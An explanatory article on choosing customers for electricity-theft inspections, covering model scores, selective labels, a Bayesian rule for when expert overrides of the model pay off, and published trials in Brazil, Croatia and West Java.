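# When experts should override the model in electricity-theft inspections

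## How a utility decides whom to inspect

Non-technical loss (NTL) is electricity that a company delivers but does not bill because of theft, a faulty meter or a recording error. It differs from technical loss, which is energy lost as heat in wires and transformers. Customers steal electricity by tampering with the meter to make it under-record, running a line around it, or bribing the meter reader to write down a lower figure. NTL also includes cases where no one is at fault, such as an old meter that has begun to run slow.

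Estimates of non-technical losses vary widely. Glauner, Meira and colleagues (2016), in *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, cite figures of up to 40% of all electricity distributed in countries such as Brazil, India, Malaysia and Lebanon. They also cite estimates of between 1 and 6 billion dollars for the United Kingdom and the United States.

A technician at the meter can usually tell whether a customer is stealing electricity, but inspecting everyone would cost too much. *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the records of 310,786 customers in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. Over about two years, State Grid, the state-owned utility, caught 4,501 of them stealing, or one in 69. Suppose that a visit costs 40 euros and that a thief, once caught, pays back 600 (both figures are invented).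 Random visits would then cost about 2,760 euros for every 600 recovered. The true share of thieves is probably higher than the share caught, but it would have to be more than four times as high for random visits to break even.

Companies therefore choose whom to inspect, and they send technicians out in campaigns. Each campaign covers a batch of customers selected because NTL seems more likely among them than among customers overall.

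### One campaign from start to finish

A company might have the staff for 500 visits next month. An analyst first chooses which customers to consider, say the 400,000 households in one province. Software then builds a profile of each customer from the company's databases. Most of the profile describes consumption, such as the last three months compared with the same months a year earlier or with similar homes nearby. The rest covers the tariff, location, meter type and results of earlier visits. The software also builds a profile of every customer technicians have already visited, as of just before the visit, and labels it with the result, NTL or no NTL.

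The model is a program that learns from these past cases which combinations of features went with NTL. The older method used rules that staff wrote by hand, such as visiting anyone whose consumption halves. Neither should be trusted blindly. Glauner and colleagues report a test on data from about 700,000 Brazilian customers in which hand-written rules did slightly worse than guessing (0.47) and a learned model did slightly better (0.55), on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

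The trained model scores each of the 400,000 customers by estimating either the probability of NTL or the energy that the company could recover. It flags the customers with the highest scores, meaning that it recommends them for inspection.

Before any inspection, an expert reviews the model's flags using the customer records. In this desk review, the expert can override the model by dismissing a flag, so that nobody visits the customer, or by adding a customer the model did not flag. An added customer normally gets a visit, which produces a result, but after a dismissal nobody learns whether there was anything to find.

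Technicians then visit the selected customers. Some visits fail because the customer is out, refuses entry or threatens the crew, but the company still pays for the journey. A technician who reaches the meter decides whether it shows NTL. The technician, too, can contradict the model, and the company treats the technician's finding as the truth. It enters the finding in its database and charges the customer for any missing electricity (the recovered energy, in kWh). *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets* (2016) describes the resulting loop, in which predictions guide the inspections and the results go back into the training data for the next campaign's model.

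### What an expert may know that the data lack

An override makes sense only if the expert knows something about the case that is not in the model's data. This private information is often an innocent reason for a fall in consumption. For example, the expert may know that a flat is a holiday home, that a bakery closed in March, or that a family has installed solar panels and now buys less from the grid.

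Each of these facts can be true without explaining the meter readings. The owners of a holiday home may have retired and moved in for good. A new tenant may have taken over the closed bakery and connected himself to the supply. Solar panels can explain a large drop in June but only a much smaller one in a northern December, and a household can install panels and tamper with its meter in the same year. An innocent explanation lowers the probability of NTL but does not reduce it to zero.

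Experts may also know of reasons to add a customer to the inspection list. A meter reader may report a broken seal or a cable with no obvious purpose, or a colleague may remember that the customer has twice turned technicians away. But seals can also break with age or be left off by an electrician who forgets to replace them, and people may refuse access because they work nights or distrust strangers. If the company logs failed visits and the model uses that log, the score already reflects refusals, and an expert who moves the customer up the list because of them counts them twice. An override is worthwhile only when the expert's knowledge changes whether the expected gain from a visit exceeds its cost, and information already in the model cannot do that.

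### The inspector's finding as an imperfect answer

The technician's report is the best evidence available, but it is sometimes wrong. In August 2019, State Grid staff in Hangzhou investigated 20 customers flagged by Hu and colleagues' model. They proved theft in three cases and strongly suspected it in six more, where they found no clear evidence. Hu and colleagues think these six customers had probably restored their meters before the visit. The model was therefore right in 15% of cases if only proven theft counts, and in 45% if all six suspicions were correct. A database that allows only "NTL" or "no NTL" would probably list the six as honest customers.

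Glauner and colleagues noticed in earlier work that inspection results are not always correct, and they suggest several causes. Customers may bribe, blackmail or threaten the technician, or hide the fraud too well for anyone to see it. Clerical mistakes can also cause fraud to be missed or an honest customer to be recorded as a fraudster. *An Economic Investigation of Corruption and Electricity Theft* also describes customers who bribe utility employees to escape detection. Hard facts are scarce, according to a World Bank note on electricity metering, but the note cites a survey by the Bangladesh chapter of Transparency International that ranked only the police and the lower judiciary as more corrupt than utility staff.

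Most of these errors are missed thefts, because a technician is far more likely to overlook a hidden bypass than to see one that isn't there. The records therefore probably understate NTL. The errors also distort evaluations of overrides, because an expert who argued against a visit will seem right whenever the technician misses the bypass or takes a bribe to ignore it.

Inspection results, though flawed, seem to be better training data than the opinions experts form from a careful study of customers' files. *Non Technical Loses Detection* (Rodríguez, Lecumberry and Fernández, 2014) compared training on experts' labels of "suspect" and "no suspect" with training on inspection results. Inspection results produced a higher F-measure, which combines precision (the share of flags that prove right) with the share of all fraud that the model catches. Using them also saved the experts hours of labelling.

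### Measures of success

Companies can judge a campaign by several conflicting measures. The hit rate, called precision in machine learning, is the share of completed inspections that find NTL. Recovered energy is measured in kWh, so one factory may outweigh a whole street of flats. Cost per visit includes wages, travel and trips where the technician could not get in. Missed theft includes theft by customers nobody visited and theft the technicians overlooked, and the company can only estimate it. Companies can also count the honest customers they disturbed with an inspection, perhaps in front of their neighbours.

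A list of four customers is enough to set two of these measures against each other. The numbers are invented.

| Customer | Probability of NTL | Recovered energy if NTL is found | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 60% | 400 kWh | 240 kWh |
| Flat B | 50% | 600 kWh | 300 kWh |
| Bakery | 20% | 6,000 kWh | 1,200 kWh |
| Workshop | 10% | 15,000 kWh | 1,500 kWh |

The flats rank first by probability of theft and the workshop last, but ranking by expected recovery reverses the order. A crew with time for two visits can expect a hit rate of 55% and 540 kWh if it goes to the flats, or 15% and 2,700 kWh if it goes to the bakery and the workshop. The second choice will also disturb more honest people (1.7 on average against 0.9) and, if the two cases are independent, has a 72% chance of finding no theft. An expert who removes the workshop from the list because theft there is unlikely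 improves the hit rate but costs the company money, so whether the override was good depends on which measure the company had in mind.

Research papers often report accuracy, the share of customers whom a model classifies correctly, but accuracy suits none of the purposes above. In an example from Glauner and colleagues, a test set has 1,000 customers, one of whom has NTL, so a model that flags nobody is 99.9% accurate. Recall, the share of NTL cases that a model catches, is also misleading on its own, because a model that flags everybody has perfect recall but sends technicians on 999 useless visits. *Spatio-Temporal Grid Intelligence* (2026) reports that the literature still focuses largely on detection performance in isolation, with little on the constraints of real deployment.

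### Selective labels

Hit rates and training data both come only from customers the utility chose to inspect. It did not choose them at random, and it doesn't know whether the others are stealing electricity. This weakness is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose that 1,000 customers have identical records showing that consumption has halved, and that 100 of them have NTL. The experts hear from meter readers where seals are broken, but this information never reaches the database. They send technicians to 200 of the 1,000, and the technicians find 80 cases. The remaining 20 cases are among the 800 customers who were not inspected. A model trained on the inspection results will learn that halved consumption means NTL in 40% of cases, although the true figure is 10%.

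*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the difference in symbols. The company wants P(Y=1 | X), the probability of NTL (Y=1) given the recorded features X. The model estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the same probability among customers whom a human chose to check (D=1). In the example, the first is 0.10 and the second is 0.40. The second figure is accurate for customers whom the experts have selected in their desk review. But if the company drops the review and visits customers with these features straight from the model's list, its hit rate among them falls from 40% to 10%. Better experts widen the gap because they leave fewer cases of NTL among the customers they pass over.

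How much harm this does depends on what the experts looked at. If they had chosen by recorded features alone, some profiles would be over-represented in the training data and others scarce. The company could correct for that by giving the scarce ones more weight, as long as it had visited at least a few of each. Weighting can't help in the example, because the 200 and the 800 look the same in the data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) defines the problem as one in which the decision to check a case depends on both recorded and unrecorded features, and both may be related to the truth. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise treats the decision-maker's extra information as making it even harder to tell whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions. In that situation, and for particular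 ways of counting errors, it can only narrow the answer to a range unless it adds further assumptions.

A common shortcut is to treat unlabelled customers as honest. Hu and colleagues did this for everyone State Grid had not caught, on the grounds that undetected thieves are very rare. That claim is hard to verify because the data don't identify undetected thieves.

Counting uninspected customers as honest also makes differences in past inspections look like differences in theft. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 customers and the same amount of theft. The company has made 900 inspections in the north and 100 in the south, with a hit rate of 20% in both, which gives 180 known cases in the north and 20 in the south. If everyone else is counted as honest, the north appears to have nine times the theft of the south. The company then uses the model to send its next crews north, where they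 find more cases, and the gap in the records grows. Training only on inspected customers avoids this error, but it leaves the model with only 100 examples from the south, so the model is unlikely to learn a method of theft used only there.

Real inspection records show such a bias. In *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017) studied a Brazilian provider whose technicians had inspected about 620,000 of its 3.6 million customers at least once. The researchers trained decision trees to predict from a customer's basic data whether the customer had ever been inspected. If the company had spread its inspections evenly, the trees could have done no better than chance, which scores 0 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Location alone scored 0.22, the highest of any single feature, and all six features together scored 0.27. These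 values are moderate, but the six features describe only the connection and its location. They leave out consumption, the usual reason for an inspection, so the full bias is probably larger. At the Spanish utility Naturgy, success in one region led the model to give high scores only to customers there.

More inspections chosen the same way do not correct the model's mistakes. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied the equivalent problem in insurance, where companies usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. If the model wrongly rates some type of claim as safe, nobody investigates that type and the mistake goes uncorrected. They propose drawing claims at random in proportion to the predicted probability, so that a claim rated at 40% is twenty times as likely to be drawn as one rated at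 2%, but the 2% claim still has a chance. In their simulations, the random draw appeared to recover the true pattern of fraud, while always choosing the highest-rated claims could fail to. The drawback is that some investigations go to cases that look unpromising, so a manager with 500 visits to assign will see a lower hit rate that month.

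## A rule for when an override pays

Every visit costs the company money, but a visit brings money in only if the customer has NTL. Let p be the probability of NTL, R the value of the electricity the company would then recover, and c the cost of the visit. On average the company gains p × R − c, so a visit pays when p exceeds c/R. If a visit costs €120 and a case of NTL brings in €600 (invented figures, like the others in this example), the break-even probability is 0.20.

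In *Fraud detection in electric power distribution*, Massaferro Saquieres, Di Martino and Fernández (2020) built a detection method for the Uruguayan utility that weighs the income recovered against the cost of inspecting, instead of tuning the model for accuracy or F-measure. They report that this can raise a company's profit.

R and c vary between customers. In *NTL detection*, Massaferro, Di Martino and Fernandez (2021) chose the customers and the technicians' routes together, which makes sense because inspecting a house next door to another visit costs little extra. If the detour costs €30, break-even drops to 0.05. If locked gates keep technicians from the meter in one visit out of five, the average recovery from a customer with NTL falls to €480 and break-even rises to 0.25. The example below ignores both complications.

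### What one observation does to the probability

Suppose a flagged customer scores 0.30. A visit looks worthwhile, since 0.30 × €600 is €180. In the desk review, the expert finds a meter reader's note that the house has stood empty all winter. This note was not among the model's inputs. Suppose that, among customers with this score, 10% of those with NTL and 30% of those without it have such a note.

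Of 1,000 customers who score 0.30, 300 have NTL and 700 are clean. The note appears for 30 of the 300 and 210 of the 700, so p for a customer with the note is 30/240, or 0.125. A visit would bring in €75 on average and cost €120. The expert is therefore right to dismiss the flag, which saves the company €45 on average, although one in eight of the customers she dismisses this way does have NTL.

The calculation is quicker in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A score of 0.30 gives odds of 3 to 7. Dividing 10% by 30% gives the note's likelihood ratio, 1/3, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

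odds after the observation = odds before × (share of NTL cases with the sign ÷ share of clean cases with the sign)

Three sevenths times one third gives odds of 1 to 7, a probability of 0.125. A ratio below 1 lowers p, and a ratio above 1 raises it. Both shares must come from customers with the same score to avoid double counting.

The rule also shows how strong a sign must be to change a decision. Break-even odds are 1 to 4, so dividing 0.25 by the odds implied by a customer's score gives the ratio that brings that customer to break-even.

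| Score | Ratio that brings p to 0.20 | What the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12.25 | A sign over 12 times as common in NTL cases |
| 0.05 | 4.75 | A sign nearly 5 times as common in NTL cases |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | A sign 1.7 times as common in clean cases |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | A sign 6 times as common in clean cases |

A vague impression that a customer "looks fine" might justify dropping a flag at 0.30. It can hardly justify dropping one at 0.60.

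The rule is hard to apply because experts seldom know the two shares. If the note turned up for 15% of NTL cases and 25% of clean ones, the ratio would be 0.6, p would be just over 0.20 and the visit would barely pay. A company can estimate the shares from past visits to customers with similar scores, but only if someone recorded the sign before the visit. If experts have always dismissed customers with that sign, the company will have almost no visits to count.

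### When the number of visits is fixed

Most campaigns have a fixed number of visits, so dismissing a flag frees a visit for another customer. Visiting the flagged customer must therefore have a higher expected gain than visiting the best customer left off the list, not just break even. If the unlisted customer scores 0.22, a visit there gains €12 on average, compared with €60 for a flag at 0.30.

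If the expert has no valid reason for preferring the 0.22 customer, the swap loses the company €48 on average. Nobody will notice this loss, because the replacement visit still pays for itself and sometimes finds NTL. With the meter reader's note, the same swap replaces a customer at 0.125 with one at 0.22 and gains €57. An expert who makes both kinds of swap therefore needs a valid reason in at least 46% of them for the company to do better than by following the list.

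That figure leaves out the expert's time. Only 240 of the 1,000 customers in the example have the note, so a gain of €57 on each comes to about €14 for every file she opens. If reading a file costs €20, the review loses money even when every override is correct. It would pay better to review only customers whose scores are close to the cut-off, or types of customer the staff tend to know something extra about.

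When the number of visits is fixed, the company should also skip a profitable visit if another would gain more. If an expert's observation lowers a flagged customer's probability of theft from 0.30 to 0.24, a visit still gains €24, but visiting a waiting customer at 0.28 would gain €48. If crew hours are the limit, the company should compare gains per hour, since a visit to a farm two hours away may take the place of visits to four flats.

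### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose the company's database records that the house is empty and the model used that entry. The entry has already lowered the customer's score from 0.56 to 0.30. An expert who multiplies the odds by one third again gets 0.125 and dismisses the flag, although the true probability is still 0.30. If the model handled the entry correctly, 30% of customers who score 0.30 have NTL, whether or not their houses are empty. Within that group, the sign is equally common among thieves and honest customers, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio of one third may be accurate for customers at large, but it is wrong for a score that already includes the sign.

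Professionals make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI program's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The program had learned from X-rays alone. The researchers treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer, and by that standard the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when they gave a very low probability of disease, but reduced it when they gave an intermediate probability.

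To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds rule in logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding:

log odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the person's own information)

For someone who reasons perfectly, b and d both equal 1, and the first term contains only what the AI adds to what the person already knows. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b was smaller than d). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Only the second error can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. A person who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, but counting shared evidence twice can move them too far and turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

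*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, examines how much shared evidence makes advice harmful. It defines overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. When overlap is low, the AI's advice helps even a person who double counts the shared evidence. When overlap is moderate, advice from a weak model makes the person's decisions worse, and it is better to withhold it until the model improves. When overlap is high, the best arrangement is either the person alone or the model alone, never the person with advice.

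Both kinds of overlap occur in a desk review. An expert who studies the same consumption curve as the model is like a radiologist looking at the same X-ray, and will probably count the same evidence twice. A note about a broken seal is closer to the clinical history, provided it isn't already in the model's data. The comparison is imperfect because specialists gave a verdict on every X-ray in the experiment, whereas a utility doesn't find out whether the flags its experts dismiss were correct.

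### Scores that mislead and inputs that are wrong

The rule treats the score as a probability, which is right only if about 30% of the customers who score 0.30 have NTL, and likewise for other scores. A model with this property is well calibrated. Theft models may not be, because their designers may have aimed at something else. In *Improving Electric Fraud Detection Using Class Imbalance Strategies*, Di Martino, Decia and colleagues (2012) combined several classifiers and judged performance by the F-measure. That measure rewards sorting customers correctly into suspicious and unsuspicious, which a model can do well without producing usable probabilities.

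The error can be large. Because thefts are rare, an analyst may train a model on a sample in which half the customers have NTL. Among real customers the share is perhaps 5%, so the odds implied by each score are 19 times too high, and a score of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 0.02. Using 0.30 in the rule would send crews on visits that lose more than €100 each.

Case-by-case overrides are a poor remedy for miscalibrated scores. If past visits show that customers who score 0.30 have NTL in 15% of cases, all of them fall below break-even, and an expert who dismisses the few she reviews leaves the rest on the list. The company should correct the scores first, then apply the expert's likelihood ratio to the corrected figure. Past visits may overstate the model's accuracy because of selective labels. When the number of visits is fixed and every customer has the same R and c, an error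 affects who gets a visit only if it changes the ranking, for example by inflating the scores of a single group such as holiday flats. An expert who notices such an error should tell the analyst, who can correct the whole group's scores at once.

When an input is plainly wrong, the expert should have it corrected and the score recalculated instead of estimating a likelihood ratio. Suppose the company replaced a customer's meter in April but the new meter's readings never reached his file, so his consumption appears to have dropped to zero and he scores 0.70. There is no likelihood ratio to estimate because the score is based on a false record. If the recalculated score is 0.04, he is no longer flagged. If nobody can recalculate it in time, the hit rate among similar customers with sound records is a better starting point than 0.70. Such errors can also hide a thief, for instance when someone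 has recorded a busy workshop as an empty store.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to account for them, but this one means he almost certainly won't go. In the terms used here, the fact is absent from the model's data and has a likelihood ratio close to zero, so it would overturn almost any score. A demolished house would have the same effect in an inspection campaign.

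Meehl meant the example as an exception. His 1954 book compared predictions by clinicians with predictions by statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly every comparison. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, written when there were 136 such studies from many fields, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician. Meehl worried that people who are free to depart from a formula will treat too many cases as broken legs. Decisive facts are rare almost by definition, so an expert who dismisses four flags in ten can't have a fact as decisive as a demolished house for each one.

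Later experiments suggest why people depart from a model too readily. In Agarwal and Moehring (2025), people who checked facts with the help of AI predictions responded too little to the AI, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was and less because they distrusted the AI.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes people's tendency to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and hypothesizes that they keep the weight constant whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't. A constant weight can lead them to rely too much on their own prediction when they know nothing extra and too little when they do. Suppose an expert always gives the two predictions equal weight. She reads the same records as the model, predicts 0.10 where the model predicts 0.30, and settles on 0.20. That puts the customer below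 the one waiting at 0.22, so she makes the worthless swap that costs €48. Next she reviews a customer who scores 0.60 but whose house she knows no longer exists. Her own estimate is 0, the average is 0.30, and a crew drives out to an empty plot.

Defenders of expert judgment have two replies. One is that the old comparisons were artificial. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, objects that researchers ran them in the laboratory and tested single, discrete decisions. He thinks this partly explains why attempts to bring statistical methods into clinical practice have generally failed. The objection has some force in medicine, where a doctor can adjust a treatment over months, but less in a desk review, which is a single decision about whether to send a crew.

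The other reply, that experts have private information, is much stronger. In the radiology experiment, seeing the clinical history, which the program didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a perfect combination of radiologist and program would score 0.88, against 0.85 for the program alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Electricity companies evidently believe that their staff also know things a model doesn't. *Identifying Irregular Power Usage by Turning Predictions into Holographic Spatial Visualizations* (2017) reports that the companies rely heavily on experts to decide whom to inspect and are reluctant to adopt machine learning on a large scale. Their reliance doesn't show that the experts' overrides are worthwhile, and the best measurements of that come from restaurant inspections, bail and child welfare.

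The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Meehl accepted that a decisive outside fact should override the prediction, and the radiology results show that outside facts are useful but that people combine them poorly with a prediction. Agarwal and colleagues would therefore have either the radiologist or the program decide most cases alone. The camps still disagree about how often an expert's reason for an override rests on information the model lacks. A company can settle that for its own staff only by recording the reasons.

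An expert's private information also doesn't help the company if his goals differ from the company's. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that a manager should delegate a decision only if she would decide the same way after seeing what the expert sees. For example, if the company judges an expert by hit rate, he will want to drop cases that are unlikely to be theft but valuable if they are, and knowing the district well will only help him justify dropping them.

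### Conditions for a dismissal and for an addition

The arithmetic above gives four conditions for dismissing a flag:

- The reason rests on a fact that the model did not use, or on an error in the data that it did use.
- The expert has checked that the fact is still true.
- Among customers with the same score, the fact is so much more common in clean cases that p × R − c falls below the gain from the customer who would take the place. If visits are unlimited, it need only fall below zero.
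- A manager who saw the same fact and cared only about the company's aims would also cancel the visit.

An addition has to meet the same tests in reverse, but the third is harder to pass because unflagged customers start from low scores. Suppose a meter reader reports a broken seal at a house that scores 0.05, and broken seals are five times as common among thieves as among honest customers with that score. The report raises p to 0.21, which is enough to justify a visit if crews have time to spare, but not enough to replace a visit to a customer flagged at 0.30. If broken seals were ten times as common among thieves, p would be 0.34, and the house should replace that customer, for an average gain of about €27.

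## Brazil, Croatia and Indonesia: reviewing flags before the visit

Published accounts of model-guided inspections in Brazil, Croatia, Indonesia and Jamaica do not explain why experts overruled the model in particular cases, so nobody outside these companies can check whether an expert knew something the model lacked. The accounts do describe how experts took part, and those from Croatia and Indonesia also include counts of visits and of the NTL that crews found.

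### Brazil: flags on a holographic map

In 2017, Patrick Glauner of the University of Luxembourg and his co-authors proposed that experts do the desk review inside a hologram. *Identifying Irregular Power Usage by Turning Predictions into Holographic Spatial Visualizations* describes the system, which they built for a Brazilian electricity company with 3.6 million customers. The company's records contained 195 million meter readings and 820,000 inspection results.

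The team trained the model only on consumption data. For each inspected customer, they took the 24 monthly readings before the latest inspection and calculated 304 features from them, such as average daily use and the change from the same month a year earlier. They then used statistical tests to remove 67 features that seemed unrelated to NTL. Only 150,700 customers had a complete two-year series, and a third of those had NTL.

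The team compared four types of model by the area under the receiver-operating curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen customer with NTL a higher score than a randomly chosen customer without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best model, a vote among 20 decision trees, reached 0.66, so it put about one pair in three in the wrong order.

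A model this weak can still improve an inspection list. If the scores of customers with and without NTL follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.66 implies that about 58% of customers in the top-scoring tenth have NTL, compared with 33% of all customers in the test. About four in ten of those flags would still be wrong, leaving many errors for an expert to correct.

To review the flags, the expert puts on a HoloLens, a pair of Microsoft glasses that project three-dimensional images into the room. She sees a neighbourhood built from Google Earth pictures, with a dot for each customer. The dot is green if the model classifies the customer's consumption as regular and red if it classifies it as irregular. The team also planned a yellow dot for borderline cases that need a manual check. The expert can walk around the neighbourhood, enlarge it with her hands, and tap a dot to see the customer's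 consumption over the past year and compare it with the neighbours' histories. She can reject any prediction that looks implausible.

The hologram combines information that the model has already used with information that it hasn't. The score is based on the customer's own consumption history, so an expert who adjusts the score for that history counts it twice. The model did not use the neighbours' histories or the aerial pictures. If every house in the street used less electricity from March onwards, for example, a shared cause such as the end of the holiday season is more likely than tampering at every house, so the expert could be justified in dismissing the flag. But the team had found in other work that neighbourhood features help a model detect NTL, so a company could give the model this information too.

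One weakness of the design is that a dot is the same red whether the model only just classifies the customer as irregular or does so with near certainty. The expert therefore can't tell how strong her reason for overruling it has to be. The team also mentions the known risk that people place too much confidence in data shown in three dimensions.

The team expected the map to make experts more productive and to raise the return on inspections, but the paper reports no test of whether the experts' changes helped. The company could have tested this without new technology by sending crews both to customers the experts removed and to customers they added, then comparing the results.

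When the paper appeared, the team was deploying the system in commercial software for finding NTL, and experts at electricity companies were using the map. One author worked for CHOICE Technologies, a company in Luxembourg. The map was not yet ready for large-scale use because the team still had to compress large areas to fit the glasses. The team was also interested in adding customers' prosperity or creditworthiness to the display, which would be risky because it could tempt experts to treat poverty as evidence of theft.

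The same researchers had already shown that the customers the company inspected were a biased sample. Such a mismatch between the customers in the training data and those the model has to score is called covariate shift. They called it one of the main obstacles to better detection and expected their models to improve once they had reduced it. It also affects how far an expert should trust the dots, because the AUC of 0.66 comes entirely from customers the company had chosen to inspect, while five in six of its customers had never been inspected. Since the map includes past inspection results, an expert can at least see which streets technicians have seldom visited and treat the colours there with more caution.

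### Croatia: 177 dismissed flags

HEP ODS, which runs Croatia's distribution network, has published counts from a desk review. In 2024 it lost about 8% of the electricity entering its network. An outside institute estimated that half of that was NTL, which cost the company €53.9 million. To reduce the loss, the company tried out a system that Penić, Hadjina and Kolaić describe in *Razvijanje metoda za analizu podataka kako bi se omogućila brza reakcija*, a 2025 conference paper on data analysis for rapid response to faults and changes in consumption.

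The company's staff held workshops that produced a long list of possible warning signs, then chose nine to develop. These include a large change in consumption after a meter replacement, identical readings at several meters on the same day, a reading that stays the same month after month, frequent manual corrections, and power generation at an address not registered as a producer. The software combines such rules with machine learning, ranks the resulting alerts and passes them to investigators.

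According to the website of Comping, the IT company that installed the system, investigators review alerts at their desks using 12 screens of information on the customer, the meter, past readings, work orders, meter replacements and any generation on site. They can reject alerts that look false. Comping says each investigator handles 600 to 800 cases a month, 20 times as many as before. That allows roughly 15 minutes per case.

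The trial ran for 14 working days, from 25 March to 11 April 2025. The software opened 376 desk investigations. Investigators ruled out any irregularity in 177 of them, and 58 were still open when the company's engineers wrote their paper. Crews inspected the other 141 customers and confirmed NTL at 60, a hit rate of 43%. Across all the company's inspections in 2024, the hit rate was 15%.

Chance alone can't explain the rise, because the margin of error for 141 visits is about eight percentage points either way. How much the investigators contributed to it depends on how many of the 177 customers they dismissed had NTL, and the company apparently sent nobody to check. The hit rate over all 318 resolved flags would have been 19% (60/318) if none of those customers had NTL and 75% (237/318) if all of them did.

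The table shows four possibilities. The last column assumes that the company had spare crews and that each case of NTL would have brought in €200, an invented figure. The cost of a visit, €22.55, is the company's own average.

| NTL cases among the 177 dismissed | Hit rate if crews had visited all 318 | Effect of the review on the hit rate | Gain or loss from not visiting the 177 |
|---|---|---|---|
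| 0 | 19% | +24 points | +€4,000 |
| 30 | 28% | +14 points | −€2,000 |
| 75 | 43% | none | −€11,000 |
| 177 | 75% | −32 points | −€31,400 |

In the second row, with 30 missed cases, the investigators would have raised the hit rate from 28% to 43% but still lost the company money. Visits in Croatia are cheap, so at €200 per case a visit pays for itself whenever the probability of NTL exceeds 11%. Dismissing the 177 customers would have been profitable only if fewer than 20 of them had NTL. If the crews had no time to spare, the dismissals would make more sense, because each would have freed a visit for a more promising customer.

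The true number is probably towards the low end. The investigators could see work orders and meter replacements that might explain an odd reading, so they probably dismissed customers with NTL less often than they kept them. But this is a judgment about what competent staff can do, and nothing in the trial supports it. Visiting 30 of the dismissed customers at random would have cost about €680 and narrowed the range considerably.

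The age of the data makes the dismissals harder to interpret. During the trial, the software used a copy of the company's database from September 2024, so the records were about six months old. Some alerts may have concerned faults that had since been repaired or customers who had since moved. An investigator with newer information would have been right to dismiss these alerts, but the software would not have raised them if it had used current records. Penić and colleagues expect better results once the company connects the system to its live database. If they are right, investigators will have fewer false alerts to remove and may contribute less to the hit rate.

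The 2024 figure is also a poor baseline. That year crews made 74,715 inspections and found 11,321 metering faults, such as defective meters and wrong connections, and 589 thefts. The faults alone make up 15.2% of inspections, which seems to be where the 15% comes from. Thefts make up 0.8%, bringing the total to 15.9%. The company does not break down the trial's 60 cases this way, so they could be mostly thefts or mostly equipment faults. Comping's website also gives the earlier success rate as 15% in one place and about 2% in another.

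The 2024 inspections also had several purposes. HEP ODS's ten-year network plan, *Desetogodišnji (2026. – 2035.) plan razvoja distribucijske mreže*, lists checks of connections and meters, targeted visits after tips from the public or staff, and analysis of meter data. If many of the 74,715 inspections were general equipment checks at addresses nobody suspected, a low hit rate is unsurprising. A fairer baseline would be the hit rate on visits that staff ordered because of a specific suspicion.

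Penić and colleagues calculate that, with a hit rate of 43%, the company could have found the same number of cases in 2024 with 26,328 inspections, saving €1.086 million. This assumes that a rate from 141 visits would hold for nearly 190 times as many. It probably wouldn't, because the system ranks its alerts and the company would have to go much further down the list. The calculation also leaves out the desk work. In the trial, investigators resolved 318 cases for every 141 that went to a crew. At that ratio, 26,328 visits would require about 59,000 desk reviews. At the speed Comping claims, those reviews would occupy six to eight investigators for a year, and their salaries would reduce the saving.

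### West Java: visits from the top of the list

In West Java, Indonesia's state electricity company, PLN, apparently sent crews to every customer the model recommended. *A Hybrid Stacking Ensemble Model with Multidimensional Features for Electricity Theft Detection* (Haramaini, Fitri and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,407 inspections, of which 8,933, or 72.0%, confirmed theft. Under the company's earlier rules, the hit rate was 15.3%.

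The area has few smart meters, so the model used monthly readings or, for prepaid customers, credit purchases. The researchers added information that the Brazilian model lacked. Their 14 features include the customer's tariff and payment record, the load on the local transformer, losses on the supply line, population density, and codes for the district and the line. Two machine-learning models each estimated the probability of theft, and a third, simpler model combined their estimates.

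The researchers scored all 2,363,717 customers and referred the 12,407 with the highest scores, about one in 190, to PLN's inspection teams. The paper doesn't mention a desk review before the visits or officers dropping anyone from the list. The number of inspections equals the number of referrals, which also suggests that nobody dismissed a flag. Oddly, no visit seems to have failed because of a locked gate or an absent customer. Perhaps the researchers counted failed visits as finding no theft, in which case the model did better than 72%.

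If officers did visit everyone on the list, the result measures the model without any help from a desk review, and anyone who wants to dismiss a flag needs strong evidence. With the invented figures of €120 for a visit and €600 for a case of NTL, cancelling a visit to a customer with a 72% probability of theft would pay only if the reviewer found a sign of innocence more than ten times as common among clean customers as among thieves, and few observations from a customer's file are that strong.

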